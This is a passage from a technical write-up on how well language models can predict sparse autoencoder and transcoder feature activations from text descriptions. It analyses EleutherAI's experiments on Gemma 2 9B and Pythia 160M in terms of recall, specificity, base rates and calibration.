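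Using only the strongest 20% of active features, about ten per token, gave a KL divergence of the same order of magnitude as using the full SAE. A random selection had to include most of the active features to do as well.

The likely reason is that a few features make up most of the vector. If feature $i$ has the value $z_i$ and a decoder direction of length 1, and the directions are at right angles to each other, then dropping a set of features $D$ produces a squared error of

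$$\Big\|\sum_{i \in D} z_i d_i\Big\|^2 = \sum_{i \in D} z_i^2$$

Because the values are squared, the strongest features dominate the sum. Suppose ten features are active, with values 10, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The squares add up to 170, and the two strongest features account for 136 of that, so keeping only those two loses 20% of the squared length. Keeping two at random loses 80% on average. Whatever the values are, keeping a random fraction $p$ of the features loses $1 - p$ of the squared length on average, so a random selection needs eight of the ten features to match the two strongest on average. Even then, it has a one-in-five chance of leaving out the strongest feature, which loses at least 59%.

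This explains the pattern but not the exact percentages, because real decoder directions are not exactly at right angles and later layers respond to some directions more than others. Later layers also can't easily recover the information carried by the missing features, because the reconstruction replaces the whole residual stream at that token and leaves no other copy there.

"The same order of magnitude" is a loose standard, since it allows a divergence several times as large as the full SAE's. EleutherAI warns that this is not sufficient and that the model's performance probably suffers significantly. The researchers had no training loss curves for Gemma, so they could not express the damage as lost training compute, the way Gao and colleagues did for GPT-4. They thought a benchmark would be a better test but left it for later work.

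In this experiment, the recall a simulator needs therefore depends on which features it finds. Recall of 20% could be roughly enough if the simulator found exactly the strongest features, but 80% could be too little if it missed important ones.

### How many a simulator finds

To measure recall, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B 32-token passages from RedPajama-V2, a large collection of web text, and had it predict from the descriptions which features were active on the last token. For each passage, it made predictions for all the active features and 1,000 randomly chosen inactive ones. They found that passage length made little difference above a certain minimum.

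The experiments varied both the simulator and the descriptions. Some descriptions were based on passages from every decile of activation strength, and others only on the passages that activated the feature most strongly. The table gives averages over more than 1,000 passages.

| Simulator | Passages behind the descriptions | Recall | Recall, middle half of passages | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
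| Llama 3.1 8B | all deciles | 0.42 | 0.28–0.54 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | strongest only | 0.34 | 0.22–0.44 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, finetuned | strongest only | 0.28 | 0.18–0.36 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, shown the fuzzing score | all deciles | 0.58 | 0.44–0.71 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, shown the detection score | all deciles | 0.57 | 0.43–0.70 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | all deciles | 0.44 | 0.29–0.56 | 0.27 | 0.84 |

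A recall of 0.42 means that the simulator finds about 21 of the 49 active features. Together with an F1 score of 0.24, it implies a precision of about 0.17, so the simulator also wrongly marks roughly 100 silent features as active, in a sample of only 1,000. The descriptions still clearly help, because a simulator that marked the same number of features at random would find only about 12% of the active ones.

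The AUC is the chance that the simulator gives a randomly chosen active feature a higher probability than a randomly chosen silent one. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC depends only on how the simulator ranks the features, not on how readily it answers "yes". It hardly varies across the table, even though recall ranges from 0.28 to 0.58. Some of the differences in recall may therefore come from how readily each simulator answers "yes" rather than how well it distinguishes active features from silent ones.

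Finetuning raised the AUC slightly, from 0.80 to 0.82, but lowered recall from 0.34 to 0.28. The recall baseline is 0.34 rather than 0.42 because the finetuned model worked from descriptions of the strongest passages. The researchers attributed the drop partly to the imbalance between active and silent features. When "no" is nearly always the right answer, a model can learn to answer "yes" less often. They thought a different mixture of training data might help.

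Replacing the 8B simulator with Llama 3.1 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters, raised recall only from 0.42 to 0.44. Paulo and colleagues also found modest gains on simulation scoring, where the same kind of descriptions had a median correlation of 0.26 with Llama 8B as the simulator, 0.29 with Llama 70B and 0.33 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These results suggest that information missing from the descriptions is a bigger problem than the simulator's inability to apply them. The evidence is limited, because all three simulators date from 2024 and a much stronger model might infer more from the same text.

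Showing the simulator each description's fuzzing or detection score helped most. Recall rose to 0.58 with the fuzzing score and 0.57 with the detection score, and according to EleutherAI specificity did not fall below that of the plain 8B model. A score contains no information about the passage, but it indicates how far to trust the description. In the version of the prompt they later published, Paulo and Belrose instruct the simulator to be more certain of its answer, whether positive or negative, when the score is higher. Researchers compute the score once per feature, so a written account could easily include it beside each description.

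### Strong features are easier to find

The simulator found features more often when they fired strongly. EleutherAI had seen the same tendency in its pipeline. Its scorer had a balanced accuracy of 76% overall, but its accuracy could fall below 40% on passages that activated the feature only weakly.

Part of the cause is how the description writer chooses its examples. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based on the strongest passages were more specific but missed more activations, and that their recall fell faster as the activations became weaker. This fits the gap in the table between 0.42 for all deciles and 0.34 for the strongest passages alone. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports the same pattern in Llama 3.2 1B, where feature descriptions had an average precision of 0.85 and recall of 0.64 when tested with detection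 and fuzzing. It attributes the lower recall to descriptions that reflect the strongest examples, often from one or a few languages, while the test also includes weaker ones.

Wider sampling only partly solves the problem, since even the descriptions based on all deciles miss more than half of the active features. The causes of a feature's weak activations may have little to do with what makes it fire strongly, and a description that covered both would then have to be longer or vaguer.

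This tendency still helps a rewrite, because the features a simulator is most likely to find are also the ones that matter most to the model's computation. A simulator with a recall of 0.42 therefore does better than a random 42% of the active features would. EleutherAI says that its simulator correctly identifies most of the highly active features, and that this can be enough for "coherent" text. The quotation marks are EleutherAI's, and they are appropriate because the evidence is a set of KL divergences, not an evaluation of generated text.

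### Wrong features that point the right way

Recall counts an active feature as missed even if the simulator marks a closely related one instead. A large SAE often has several features for closely related things, and substituting one for another may hardly change the decoded vector.

Suppose the true feature has the value $z$ and the direction $d$, and the simulator instead marks a feature with the direction $d'$ and gives it the same value. If both directions have length 1, the squared error is

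$$\|z d - z d'\|^2 = 2z^2\,(1 - d \cdot d')$$

If the substitute feature has a cosine similarity $d \cdot d'$ of 0.8 with the original, the error is $0.4z^2$. Leaving the feature out would give an error of $z^2$, so the substitute reduces the error by 60%. If the cosine similarity is below 0.5, the substitute gives a larger error than leaving the feature out.

To look for such near misses, the researchers paired the features the simulator marked as active with the features that were actually active, and measured the cosine similarity of each pair's decoder directions. They made the comparison as lenient as possible by using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity.

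An average similarity well above the recall would be a sign of near misses, where the simulator chose features similar to the ones it missed. For example, if the simulator gets two of four active features exactly right, each of those has a similarity of 1 and the recall is 0.5. If its other two choices are unrelated to the features it missed, with similarities near 0, the average is also about 0.5. If one of them instead has a similarity of 0.8 to a missed feature, the average rises to about 0.7.

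EleutherAI did not see this. The researchers concluded that the simulator was not choosing similar features in place of the true ones. (They compare the alignment with "specificity" at this point, but the argument only works if they mean recall.)

This result is weaker than it looks, though. The pairing probably used the same predictions as the recall test. If so, the simulator could only choose among the active features and 1,000 random silent ones. A particular close neighbour of an active feature had less than a 1% chance of being among them, so the simulator could rarely make a near miss. It might make many if it chose from the whole dictionary, especially since descriptions often fail to distinguish features with similar decoder directions.

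### When a strong feature is missing

The researchers also put the features the simulator selected back into Gemma and measured the KL divergence over 1,000 passages. They made the task easier in two ways, which they call "cheating". They gave each active feature that the simulator identified its true activation value from the encoder, and they kept inactive features at zero regardless of the simulator's predictions. The only error the simulator could still make was to miss an active feature.

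Methods with higher recall had a lower divergence. But the divergence varied far more from passage to passage than with the full SAE, and on some passages it exceeded 10 nats even though the simulator had found more than half of the active features. In these cases the simulator had missed some of the strongest features. If the original model is practically certain of the next token, a divergence of 10 nats means that the altered model gives that token a probability of about 1 in 22,000. EleutherAI reports medians and interquartile ranges because of these extreme cases.

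Such failures would be common even with a simulator that was good at finding strong features. If the ten strongest features matter and the simulator finds each one 80% of the time, independently of the others, it finds all ten on only $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, of tokens. At 95% per feature, it finds all ten on about 60% of tokens. Missing the strongest feature can remove a large part of the vector, though missing the tenth strongest may do little harm.

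Another reason a single omission can be so harmful may be that the missing feature was cancelling unwanted parts of other features. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few very large values make the activation vectors vary mostly along one direction. An SAE can rebuild that direction from several features that also point partly elsewhere, as long as the unwanted parts cancel. If one feature adds (10, 3) and another adds (10, −3), the sum is (20, 0). Omitting the second feature leaves (10, 3), which is half as long as it should be in the main direction and has an error of 3 in the other.

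In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the unwanted component of each important feature, the part outside the dominant direction. This reproduced 88% to 100% of the average rise in loss from removing the whole feature. In GPT-2, removing one feature could raise perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, by 17%.

It is unclear how much this matters for the Gemma experiment. Of the ten models they studied, Gemma 2 9B was the least dominated by a single direction, which accounted for 70% of its variance, compared with 99.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B. They also trained their own SAEs on Gemma, but they cite earlier work by Sun and colleagues that found pairs of features with opposing directions in Google's published ones. Cancellation could explain some of the worst cases in EleutherAI's results, but nobody has checked those cases for it.

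### Predicting how strongly a feature fires

In the remaining test, the simulator predicted activation values. The researchers used only features that were active on the last token, so the simulator didn't have to identify them. It read each feature's description and the passage, then chose a number from 0 to 9.

They compared its answers with two measures of how strongly the feature actually fired. The "activation bin" is the activation value rescaled to run from 0 to 9, and the quantile is the value's rank among the feature's other activations. For example, if a feature's values go up to 45 and it fires at 10, the bin is 2. If 70% of the feature's activations are weaker than 10, that value is at the 70th percentile.

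| What the simulator saw | Correlation with activation bin | Correlation with quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions from all deciles | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Descriptions from the strongest passages | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Fuzzing score added | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Detection score added | 0.17 | 0.08 |

Higher predictions went with higher true values on average, but the spread was so large that EleutherAI considered reliable prediction impossible with these descriptions. The best correlation, 0.21, accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the activation bins ($0.21^2 \approx 0.04$). The simulator also predicted numbers at the low and high ends of the scale more often than those in the middle. Averaging over the probabilities it gave to all ten numbers, instead of taking the most likely one, produced nearly the same distribution.

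Descriptions from the strongest passages did best here, although they were worse for finding active features. This may be because they describe the feature's typical case more narrowly, which would make a close fit a better sign of a strong activation. But the differences are small.

The wording of the simulator's prompt may be part of the problem. In their later prompt, Paulo and Belrose ask how much the marked token "represents the feature", and reserve 9 for tokens that match the description exactly. (Their main text gives the scale as zero to ten, but the prompt uses 0 to 9.) How well a token fits a description can differ from how strongly the feature fires on it. The word "stop" in "don't stop" would fit the description of the earlier toy feature equally well in a song and in a safety manual, but the activation values might be very different, and the description would give no indication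 of which was higher.

Wrong values can make the vector inaccurate even when every feature is right. In the earlier toy example, the true values for "Please don't stop" were 4 for feature 1 and 2 for feature 2, and the decoder returned (4, 2, 0). Suppose a simulator finds these two features but gives them the values 1 and 5. Recall and precision are both perfect, but the decoder returns (1, 5, 0). The squared difference from the SAE's vector is $3^2 + 3^2 = 18$. Leaving out both features would have given 20, so finding them barely reduces the error. The later layers receive a strong signal about politeness and a weak one about the word "stop", the reverse of what they should receive.

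In this example, giving both features a fixed value of 3 would have worked better than predicting their values. The decoder would have returned (3, 3, 0), with a squared difference of only 2. A fixed value for each feature, such as its average when active, would be good enough if Paulo and colleagues are right that knowing when a feature fires captures most of its variance.

Whether this is true depends on how much the active values vary. Suppose a feature fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and its values when it fires have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Its variance over all tokens is

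$$p\,\sigma^2 + p(1-p)\,\mu^2$$

Perfectly predicting whether a feature is on or off removes the second term and leaves $p\,\sigma^2$. For a feature that rarely fires, the remaining share of the variance is close to $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$. This share is 20% if the standard deviation is half the mean, in which case the argument holds, but it rises to half if the two are equal.

The average would probably be nearly as accurate as the simulator's predictions, given the low correlations in the table, and it needs only one extra number per feature. But its error would be largest when a feature fires much more strongly than usual, and such a feature is likely to be one of the few that are essential to the model's computation on that token.

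## Why a 90% success rate on silent features is far too low

EleutherAI's recall test on Gemma 2 9B included only 1,000 silent features for each passage. A full substitute for the encoder has to judge all 131,072 features on every token, and only about 50 of those are active. According to EleutherAI, the simulator correctly marks about 90% of silent features as silent. The 10% it gets wrong is a bigger problem than its low recall of 42%, because silent features far outnumber active ones.

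### From specificity to precision

Suppose a dictionary has $N$ features, $k$ of them are active on a token, and the simulator has recall $r$ and specificity $s$. It correctly marks $rk$ features as active and wrongly marks $(1-s)(N-k)$, so

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rk}{rk + (1-s)(N-k)}$$

With $N = 131{,}072$, $k = 50$ and $r = 0.42$, the simulator finds 21 active features. The table shows how many silent features it wrongly marks as active. These figures are calculated rather than measured, with recall held fixed.

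| Specificity | True positives | False positives | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 21 | 13,102 | 0.16% | 0.003 |
| 99% | 21 | 1,310 | 1.6% | 0.03 |
| 99.9% | 21 | 131 | 14% | 0.21 |
| 99.99% | 21 | 13 | 62% | 0.50 |

At 90% specificity, a "yes" from the simulator is still informative, because the simulator marks 42% of active features as active and 10% of silent ones. A "yes" therefore multiplies the odds that a feature is active by 4.2. For a randomly chosen feature, this only improves the odds from about 1:2,620 to about 1:624.

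EleutherAI makes the same calculation for 90% and concludes that a rewrite needs a specificity of 99.9% to 99.99%. This range appears to be estimated from the counts, since the researchers did not run Gemma at different levels of specificity. Even 99.9% looks too low, because it would still give six false positives for every true one. There would be equal numbers of each at about 99.98%. Paulo and Belrose make a similar argument for their Pythia transcoder, where 99% specificity over 32,768 features would give about 320 false positives, while only 32 features are truly active.

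People who build software to detect network intrusions have the same difficulty, because attacks are rare. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits Stefan Axelsson's 2000 warning that such software needs a very low false-alarm rate to be useful. It puts the rate for most machine-learning detectors at about one false alarm per hundred harmless events, with a rare exception reaching one per thousand. That exception would only just meet the lower end of EleutherAI's range.

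### Why the measured F1 was so much higher

EleutherAI reported an F1 score of 0.24, about 75 times the 0.003 in the table. The difference comes from the sample. In terms of counts,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of true positives, false positives and missed active features. In the test, the simulator found about 21 active features, missed 29, and wrongly marked about 100 of the 1,000 silent ones. This gives 42/171, or 0.25, close to the reported score. Over the whole dictionary, the same simulator would have about 13,100 false positives, and F1 would be 42/13,173, or 0.003.

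Active features made up nearly 5% of the test but only 0.04% of the dictionary. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that precision and recall can mislead when sampling inflates the share of the rare class in this way. EleutherAI had a good practical reason for the small sample, since testing every feature would have taken 131,072 judgments per token. EleutherAI also notes in the post that precision over the full dictionary is low.

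The AUC of 0.82 is easy to misread because it does not depend on the proportion of active features. On average, 18% of silent features outrank an active one, which is about 23,600 features in the whole dictionary. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, show that ROC plots, the curves from which AUC is calculated, can mislead when one class is much larger than the other. People tend to take high specificity as a sign of reliable predictions, even though most of the positive predictions may be wrong.

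In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures for this weakness. One of their tests starts with the correct labels for a unit and adds random false positives until the number of positive labels doubles, which should lower the score on any useful measure. For a feature that fires on 0.04% of tokens, the average rate in the Gemma SAE, this lowers precision from 1 to 0.5 and F1 from 1 to 0.67, but balanced accuracy only from 1 to 0.9998. Balanced accuracy and AUC failed the test. F1 and ordinary correlation passed, but correlation failed on top-and-random samples of the kind OpenAI had used for GPT-2.

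### Raising the threshold

The simulator gives a probability for each feature, but marking only the features with the highest probabilities doesn't solve the problem. EleutherAI tried this and estimated the number of features marked across the dictionary. With a threshold of 50%, the simulator marked about 9,000 features and found 40% of the active ones. With a threshold of 99.9%, it still marked about 170, over three times the correct number, and found almost none of the active ones.

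The post gives the last result as "1% of the time", which probably means that each active feature had a 1% chance of being among the 170. (If it meant that the 170 included an active feature on only 1% of tokens, the simulator would have done worse than chance, because 170 randomly chosen features would include one on about 6% of tokens.) On the first reading, the higher threshold cut the number of marked features by 98%, but it also cut the number of active features found by about 98%, from 20 per token to an average of 0.5. Precision was 0.2% at the lower threshold and 0.3% at the higher one.

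EleutherAI also considered a threshold that would mark 50 features as active on average, which is the correct number. Most of the time, none of the marked features was actually active.

These results show that EleutherAI's simulator is badly overconfident. Of the features it marked as active with more than 99.9% confidence, only about one in 300 was active. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) calls a model well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that predictions made with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time. Language models are often overconfident, though rarely by this much. Dhar and colleagues found similar patterns of overconfidence in the three models they used to train a correction method, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

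One possible cause is that the probability of an answer reflects how clearly the text points to it rather than how likely it is to be true. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) examined models that write out their reasoning before giving a label. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with reasoning for the opposite label, the models switched labels and still gave the new label a probability near 1, so the probability seemed to reflect how clearly the reasoning supported a label. A simulator that answers directly may do something similar. If a description says "the word 'stop'" and the marked token is "stop", the text clearly points to "yes", even if the feature fires on only one "stop" in ten.

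Better calibration alone would not fix the problem. A correction that applies the same rule to every answer changes the probabilities but keeps the features in the same order, so silent features that outrank active ones would still do so. With a perfect correction of this kind, the simulator would assign a probability of 0.3% where it now assigns 99.9%. This would be accurate but wouldn't help in choosing which features to mark.

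A separate correction for each feature can change the order, because features differ greatly in how often they fire. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) discusses features active on more than 10%, or even 50%, of tokens. A prediction that one of these features is active is much more likely to be right than the same prediction for a feature that fires once in a million tokens. Paulo and Belrose later applied a separate correction to each feature in Pythia.

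### What false positives do to the vector

The decoder also adds in the directions of features that the simulator marked by mistake. A simplified case shows how much this matters. Suppose every active feature has the value 1, the simulator gives the value 1 to everything it marks, and all the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Each missed feature and each false positive then adds 1 to the squared error:

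$$\|\hat{x} - \tilde{x}\|^2 = (k - TP) + FP$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's own reconstruction (without its constant term) and $\tilde{x}$ is the vector decoded from the simulated values. Leaving out every feature would give an error of $k$, which is 50 in this example. The simulation therefore does better only if it has more true positives than false positives, which means a precision above 50%. Its error is about 13,131 at 90% specificity and still 160 at 99.9%. At 99.99% it is 42, slightly better than leaving out every feature.

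Scaling down the decoded vector reduces the error. In this simplified case, the best scale factor equals the precision, and the scaled vector recovers a share of the squared length equal to precision times recall. At 90% specificity, the best scale factor is close to zero and the share recovered is 0.07%. The share rises to 0.7% at 99% specificity, 6% at 99.9% and 26% at 99.99%.

Keeping only the 50 highest predictions also limits the number of false positives. But if all 50 are wrong, as they usually were with EleutherAI's threshold, the error is 100, twice the error from leaving out every feature.

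Real features depart from this case in ways that could make the result better or worse. The simulator is more likely to find strong features, so 42% recall may recover much more than 42% of the squared length, and false positives would do less harm if their predicted values were small. But real directions overlap, because the dictionary has far more features than the vector has entries. If $M$ false positives have an average cosine similarity of $c$ with each other, the squared length of their sum is

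$$M + M(M-1)\,c$$

For random directions, $c$ is close to zero. But the false positives are not random. Their descriptions all seem to fit the same passage, so many of the features may point in related directions. With 13,102 false positives, an average similarity of 0.01 would make the squared length of their sum about 130 times larger than if $c$ were zero.

A larger dictionary requires higher specificity, because the number of silent features grows while the number of active ones may stay about the same. With 50 active features and a recall of 0.42, false positives equal true positives at a specificity of 99.87% for a dictionary of 16,384 features and 99.98% for one of 131,072. For a dictionary of 16 million, the size Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4, that specificity would be 99.9999%.

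Features in larger dictionaries may be easier to describe, and Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions scored higher for SAEs with more features. But to keep the number of false positives from growing, the false-positive rate would have to fall by a factor of eight between the first two sizes and by a factor of over a hundred between the last two. The conditions for a readable account therefore conflict, because a larger dictionary captures more of what the model computes but leaves the simulator more silent features to rule out.

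### Choosing from a shortlist

EleutherAI's 99.9% figure assumes that the simulator labels every feature in the dictionary. If it judged only 1,000 candidates, including all 50 active features, a specificity of 97.8% would be enough to produce as many true positives as false positives. It would also need far fewer judgments.

The difficulty is choosing the candidates. If the SAE's encoder chooses them, the shortlist already contains part of the answer. EleutherAI's recall test worked this way, with about 1,050 candidates. Picking one feature from 131,072 takes 17 bits, and picking one from 1,050 takes about 10. The shortlist therefore supplies about 7 bits for each active feature, or 350 bits per token, which come from the model's activations, not the descriptions. In the test where the researchers kept silent features at zero, they in effect used a perfect shortlist.

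A shortlist based only on text would avoid this objection, and a scoring method from Paulo and colleagues could be adapted to produce one. Their method uses a small embedding model to turn a feature's description and a set of passages into vectors, then checks whether the passages that activate the feature are closer to the description than the other passages are. To produce a shortlist, the adapted method would start from a passage and look for the closest descriptions.

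Any active feature that the search misses can't be recovered later. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (Kumar, 2026) proves that if a shortlist contains a share $\rho$ of the true labels, recall can't exceed $\rho$ and F1 can't exceed $2\rho/(1+\rho)$. In one dataset, an embedding model shortlisted 32 of 100 subject labels for each legal document. It kept only 31.2% of the true labels, about what a random choice would keep, which limited F1 to roughly 0.47.

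Embeddings may work even less well for SAE features, because an embedding represents a whole passage while a feature fires on particular tokens. Paulo and Belrose used an embedding model to compare passages in their work on scoring without descriptions, and found that the main weakness was the model's low sensitivity to the activating token. In "Please don't stop", such a model might suggest much the same features for "don't" as for "stop".

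*In-Context Learning for Extreme Multi-Label Classification* (2024) describes a method in which a language model guesses some labels in its own words, a search finds the closest matches in the full list, and a language model ranks them. If the frequency of each label is known, the search can favour the common ones. A simulator could use the same procedure, with each feature's firing rate printed next to its description. The firing rates come from the encoder, but each is a single number that does not depend on the current token, so they reveal much less than a list of candidates chosen from the model's activations.

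A table of the features that have fired on each word might produce a better shortlist. But much of the prediction would then come from the table, so a reader would need it as well as the descriptions. Gao and colleagues tried an intermediate approach, in which the descriptions are short word patterns with wildcards. A program can check these against a passage without asking a language model about every feature. The patterns take much less computation to check than English sentences, but Gao and colleagues consider them substantially less expressive.

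## Replacing one layer of Pythia 160M with described features

In most of its Gemma tests, EleutherAI gave the simulator part of the answer, such as the true activation values or a short list of candidate features. In January 2025, Paulo and Belrose published an experiment that didn't give this help. They used a much smaller model, Pythia 160M, and a dictionary a quarter of the size. A language model predicted the value of every feature from its description. When these predictions replaced one layer's encoder, Pythia predicted text about as well as it did with that layer's output removed.

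### The procedure

To replace the feedforward part of Pythia's sixth layer, Paulo and Belrose first trained a transcoder on 8 billion tokens. The transcoder has a skip connection and 32,768 features, 32 of which are active on each token. They also trained an SAE on the residual stream at the same layer and ran the same tests on it. They used EleutherAI's pipeline to generate a one-sentence description of each feature.

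Paulo and Belrose used Llama 3 8B as the simulator. For each of 10,000 passages, it predicted from the descriptions how strongly every feature fired on the last token. They wrote in the prompt that most tokens would be unrelated to a given description, and that for related tokens the simulator should answer 1 more often than 2, and 2 more often than 3.

The predicted values then went to the transcoder's decoder. The simulator replaced only the encoder, so the skip connection still received the model's own vector.

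The simulator made predictions only for the last token, so the layer's output on earlier tokens did not come from text descriptions. Attention heads in later layers could still use accurate vectors from those tokens. They would lose this advantage if the layer's output were replaced at every token.

### Why they chose a transcoder

A transcoder can stand in for the layer, and there was also evidence that its features are easier to describe. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, trained SAEs and transcoders on the same feedforward layers, then had Llama 3.1 70B write and score the descriptions. These are their results for Pythia 160M, with 32,768 features and 32 active per token:

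| | SAE on the layer's output | Transcoder | Transcoder with skip connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Detection | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Simulation (correlation) | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Rise in cross-entropy loss | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |

The fuzzing and detection scores come from 500 features, but the simulation scores come from only 50. Skip transcoders also scored higher than SAEs in Pythia 410M, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. The gap was smaller in Gemma, where the fuzzing score was 80.5% for SAEs and 84.6% for skip transcoders. Descriptions of transcoder features also stayed accurate at weaker activations than descriptions of SAE features did. That should help a rewrite, since the Gemma simulator missed weak activations most often.

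Dunefsky and colleagues had earlier found no such advantage. They examined 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features from Pythia 410M without knowing which were which, and judged the two kinds about equally interpretable. Both results may be right, because Dunefsky and colleagues looked only at the passages that activated each feature most strongly, where SAE features are also clearest, and trained their SAE on the layer's input instead of its output.

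Neither comparison covers SAEs on the residual stream, the kind Paulo and Belrose used in the rewrite. When Paulo and colleagues first tested the description pipeline, these SAEs scored slightly better than SAEs on feedforward outputs, so the transcoder's lead over the SAE may be somewhat smaller in the rewrite than in the table.

The averages in the table also weight every feature equally, although frequent features affect a rewrite on many more tokens. Weighting features by how often they fire can change which dictionary scores better, as Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) found for a different pair of dictionaries in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*. They trained binary transcoders, in which every active feature has the value 1, on the small model SmolLM2 135M. On fuzzing, these matched or beat ordinary transcoders when all features had equal weight, but often did worse when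 features were weighted by how often they fired. Some binary features fired on more than half of all tokens and had no recognisable meaning.

Binary features would otherwise suit a text rewrite, because a simulator would only have to predict whether each one fires, but they also raised the model's loss more than ordinary features did. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the uninterpretable information usually carried by weak activations had moved into the very frequent features.

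### Turning predictions into activation values

The simulator's specificity on Pythia was about 80%, lower than the 90% on Gemma. On a typical token, 32,736 features are inactive, and at 80% specificity the simulator would wrongly mark about 6,500 of them as active. Even if it found all 32 active features, precision would be 0.5%. The predictions were also on the wrong scale, because the simulator outputs a number from 0 to 9 while each feature has its own range of activation values.

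Paulo and Belrose corrected for both problems with quantile normalization, which keeps the order of a feature's predictions but replaces the numbers:

$$\tilde{z} = F_{\text{true}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{pred}}(a)\big)$$

$a$ is the simulator's prediction for a feature on one passage, and $F_{\text{pred}}(a)$ is the share of that feature's predictions, across all passages, that are no higher than $a$. $F_{\text{true}}^{-1}$ gives the feature's true activation at the same rank in a sample of 10 million tokens, including those on which the feature is inactive. With 32 of 32,768 features active on each token, the average feature is active on one token in 1,024, so all but the top 0.1% of its predictions become zero.

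Suppose a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "can't", but its description is "the word 'stop'", which is too broad. Out of ten tokens, it fires on two, with values 5 and 2.

| Token and its context | Prediction | True value | Normalized prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" in "please don't stop" | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| "stop" in "at the bus stop" | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| "stop" in "I can't stop" | 6 | 2 | 0 |
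| "stopped" in "it stopped raining" | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| "halt" in "came to a halt" | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| five unrelated tokens | 1 each | 0 | 0 |

Before normalization, the simulator gives every token a positive value, and the squared errors add up to 120. After normalization, only two tokens have positive values, which is the correct number. The value for "don't stop" is exactly right, and the total squared error falls to 8, compared with 29 if the feature were set to zero throughout. But normalization also removes "can't stop", which the simulator had rated fairly highly, and keeps the bus stop instead because it ranked higher.

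The method reduces false positives but misses more real activations. It fixes how often each feature fires, so each remaining false positive takes the place of a real activation. If the simulator ranks the wrong tokens highest, normalization still gives them realistic values. In the example, if the two highest predictions had both been on tokens where the feature was inactive, the error would have been 58, twice the error from setting the feature to zero.

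A short calculation gives the break-even point. The normalized predictions $\tilde{z}$ have the same distribution as the true values $z$, and therefore the same average square, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{z} - z)^2\big] = 2\,(1 - c)\;\mathbb{E}\big[z^2\big], \qquad c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\tilde{z}\,z]}{\mathbb{E}[z^2]}$$

Setting the feature to zero gives an error of $\mathbb{E}[z^2]$, so normalized predictions are better only if $c$ is above 0.5. For a feature that is nearly always silent, $c$ is almost the same as the correlation between predicted and true values. The simulation score for skip transcoders in the table above was 0.47. It came from the larger Llama 70B on passages that all activated the feature, which is an easier task than the one given to Llama 8B here. Normalization can change the correlation somewhat, but $c$ was probably below 0.5 for a typical feature.

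Multiplying each normalized prediction by $c$ would reduce the squared error to $(1 - c^2)\,\mathbb{E}[z^2]$, which is never more than the error from zeroing the feature. With $c = 0.3$, the normalized predictions have 1.4 times the error of zeroing, and the scaled ones have 0.91 times. But the scaled activations would be weaker than real ones, and a lower squared error does not guarantee better predictions of the next token.

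### Comparison with less-trained versions of Pythia

EleutherAI had no training curves for Gemma, but Pythia's are public. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released 144 checkpoints for each model, one for every 2.1 billion tokens of training. Paulo and Belrose could therefore describe the damage from each replacement by giving the share of the training data an ordinary Pythia had seen when its loss was about the same as that of the model with the replaced layer.

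| Replacement | Checkpoint with about the same loss |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its own encoder | 25% of the training data |
| Residual-stream SAE with its own encoder | 10% |
| Transcoder with every value predicted from text | 10–15% |

Zero ablation gave a loss close to that of the text version. Even a perfect simulator could only have brought the model up to the 25% level, so the experiment could have shown only a small benefit from the descriptions.

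The SAE with exact activation values did no better than the transcoder with values predicted from text. This is due more to what they replace than to the quality of the text, since the SAE replaces the whole residual stream and the transcoder replaces only one layer's contribution to it.

These percentages measure the damage only roughly, partly because small Pythia models get worse late in training. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) observed this in models of up to 410 million parameters in *Why do small language models underperform?* Pythia 160M's perplexity on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, rose from 30.5 at its best checkpoint to 33.4 at its final one. An earlier checkpoint would therefore match even the unmodified final model, and 25% does not mean a quarter of the way to a perfect score.

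Another distortion makes the altered model look better than it is. Training normally ends with a gradual reduction in the learning rate, which improves the model, but intermediate checkpoints are saved before that reduction is complete. A model trained on only a quarter of the data, with the full reduction at the end, would probably beat the 25% checkpoint.

Small differences in loss can also correspond to large differences in training data. In the comparison of transcoders and SAEs, the skip transcoder raised Pythia's loss by 0.73%. Pythia's loss on 1,000 of the rewriting passages was 3.19 nats, so a similar percentage rise there would be only about 0.02 nats.

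### Replacing only some of the features

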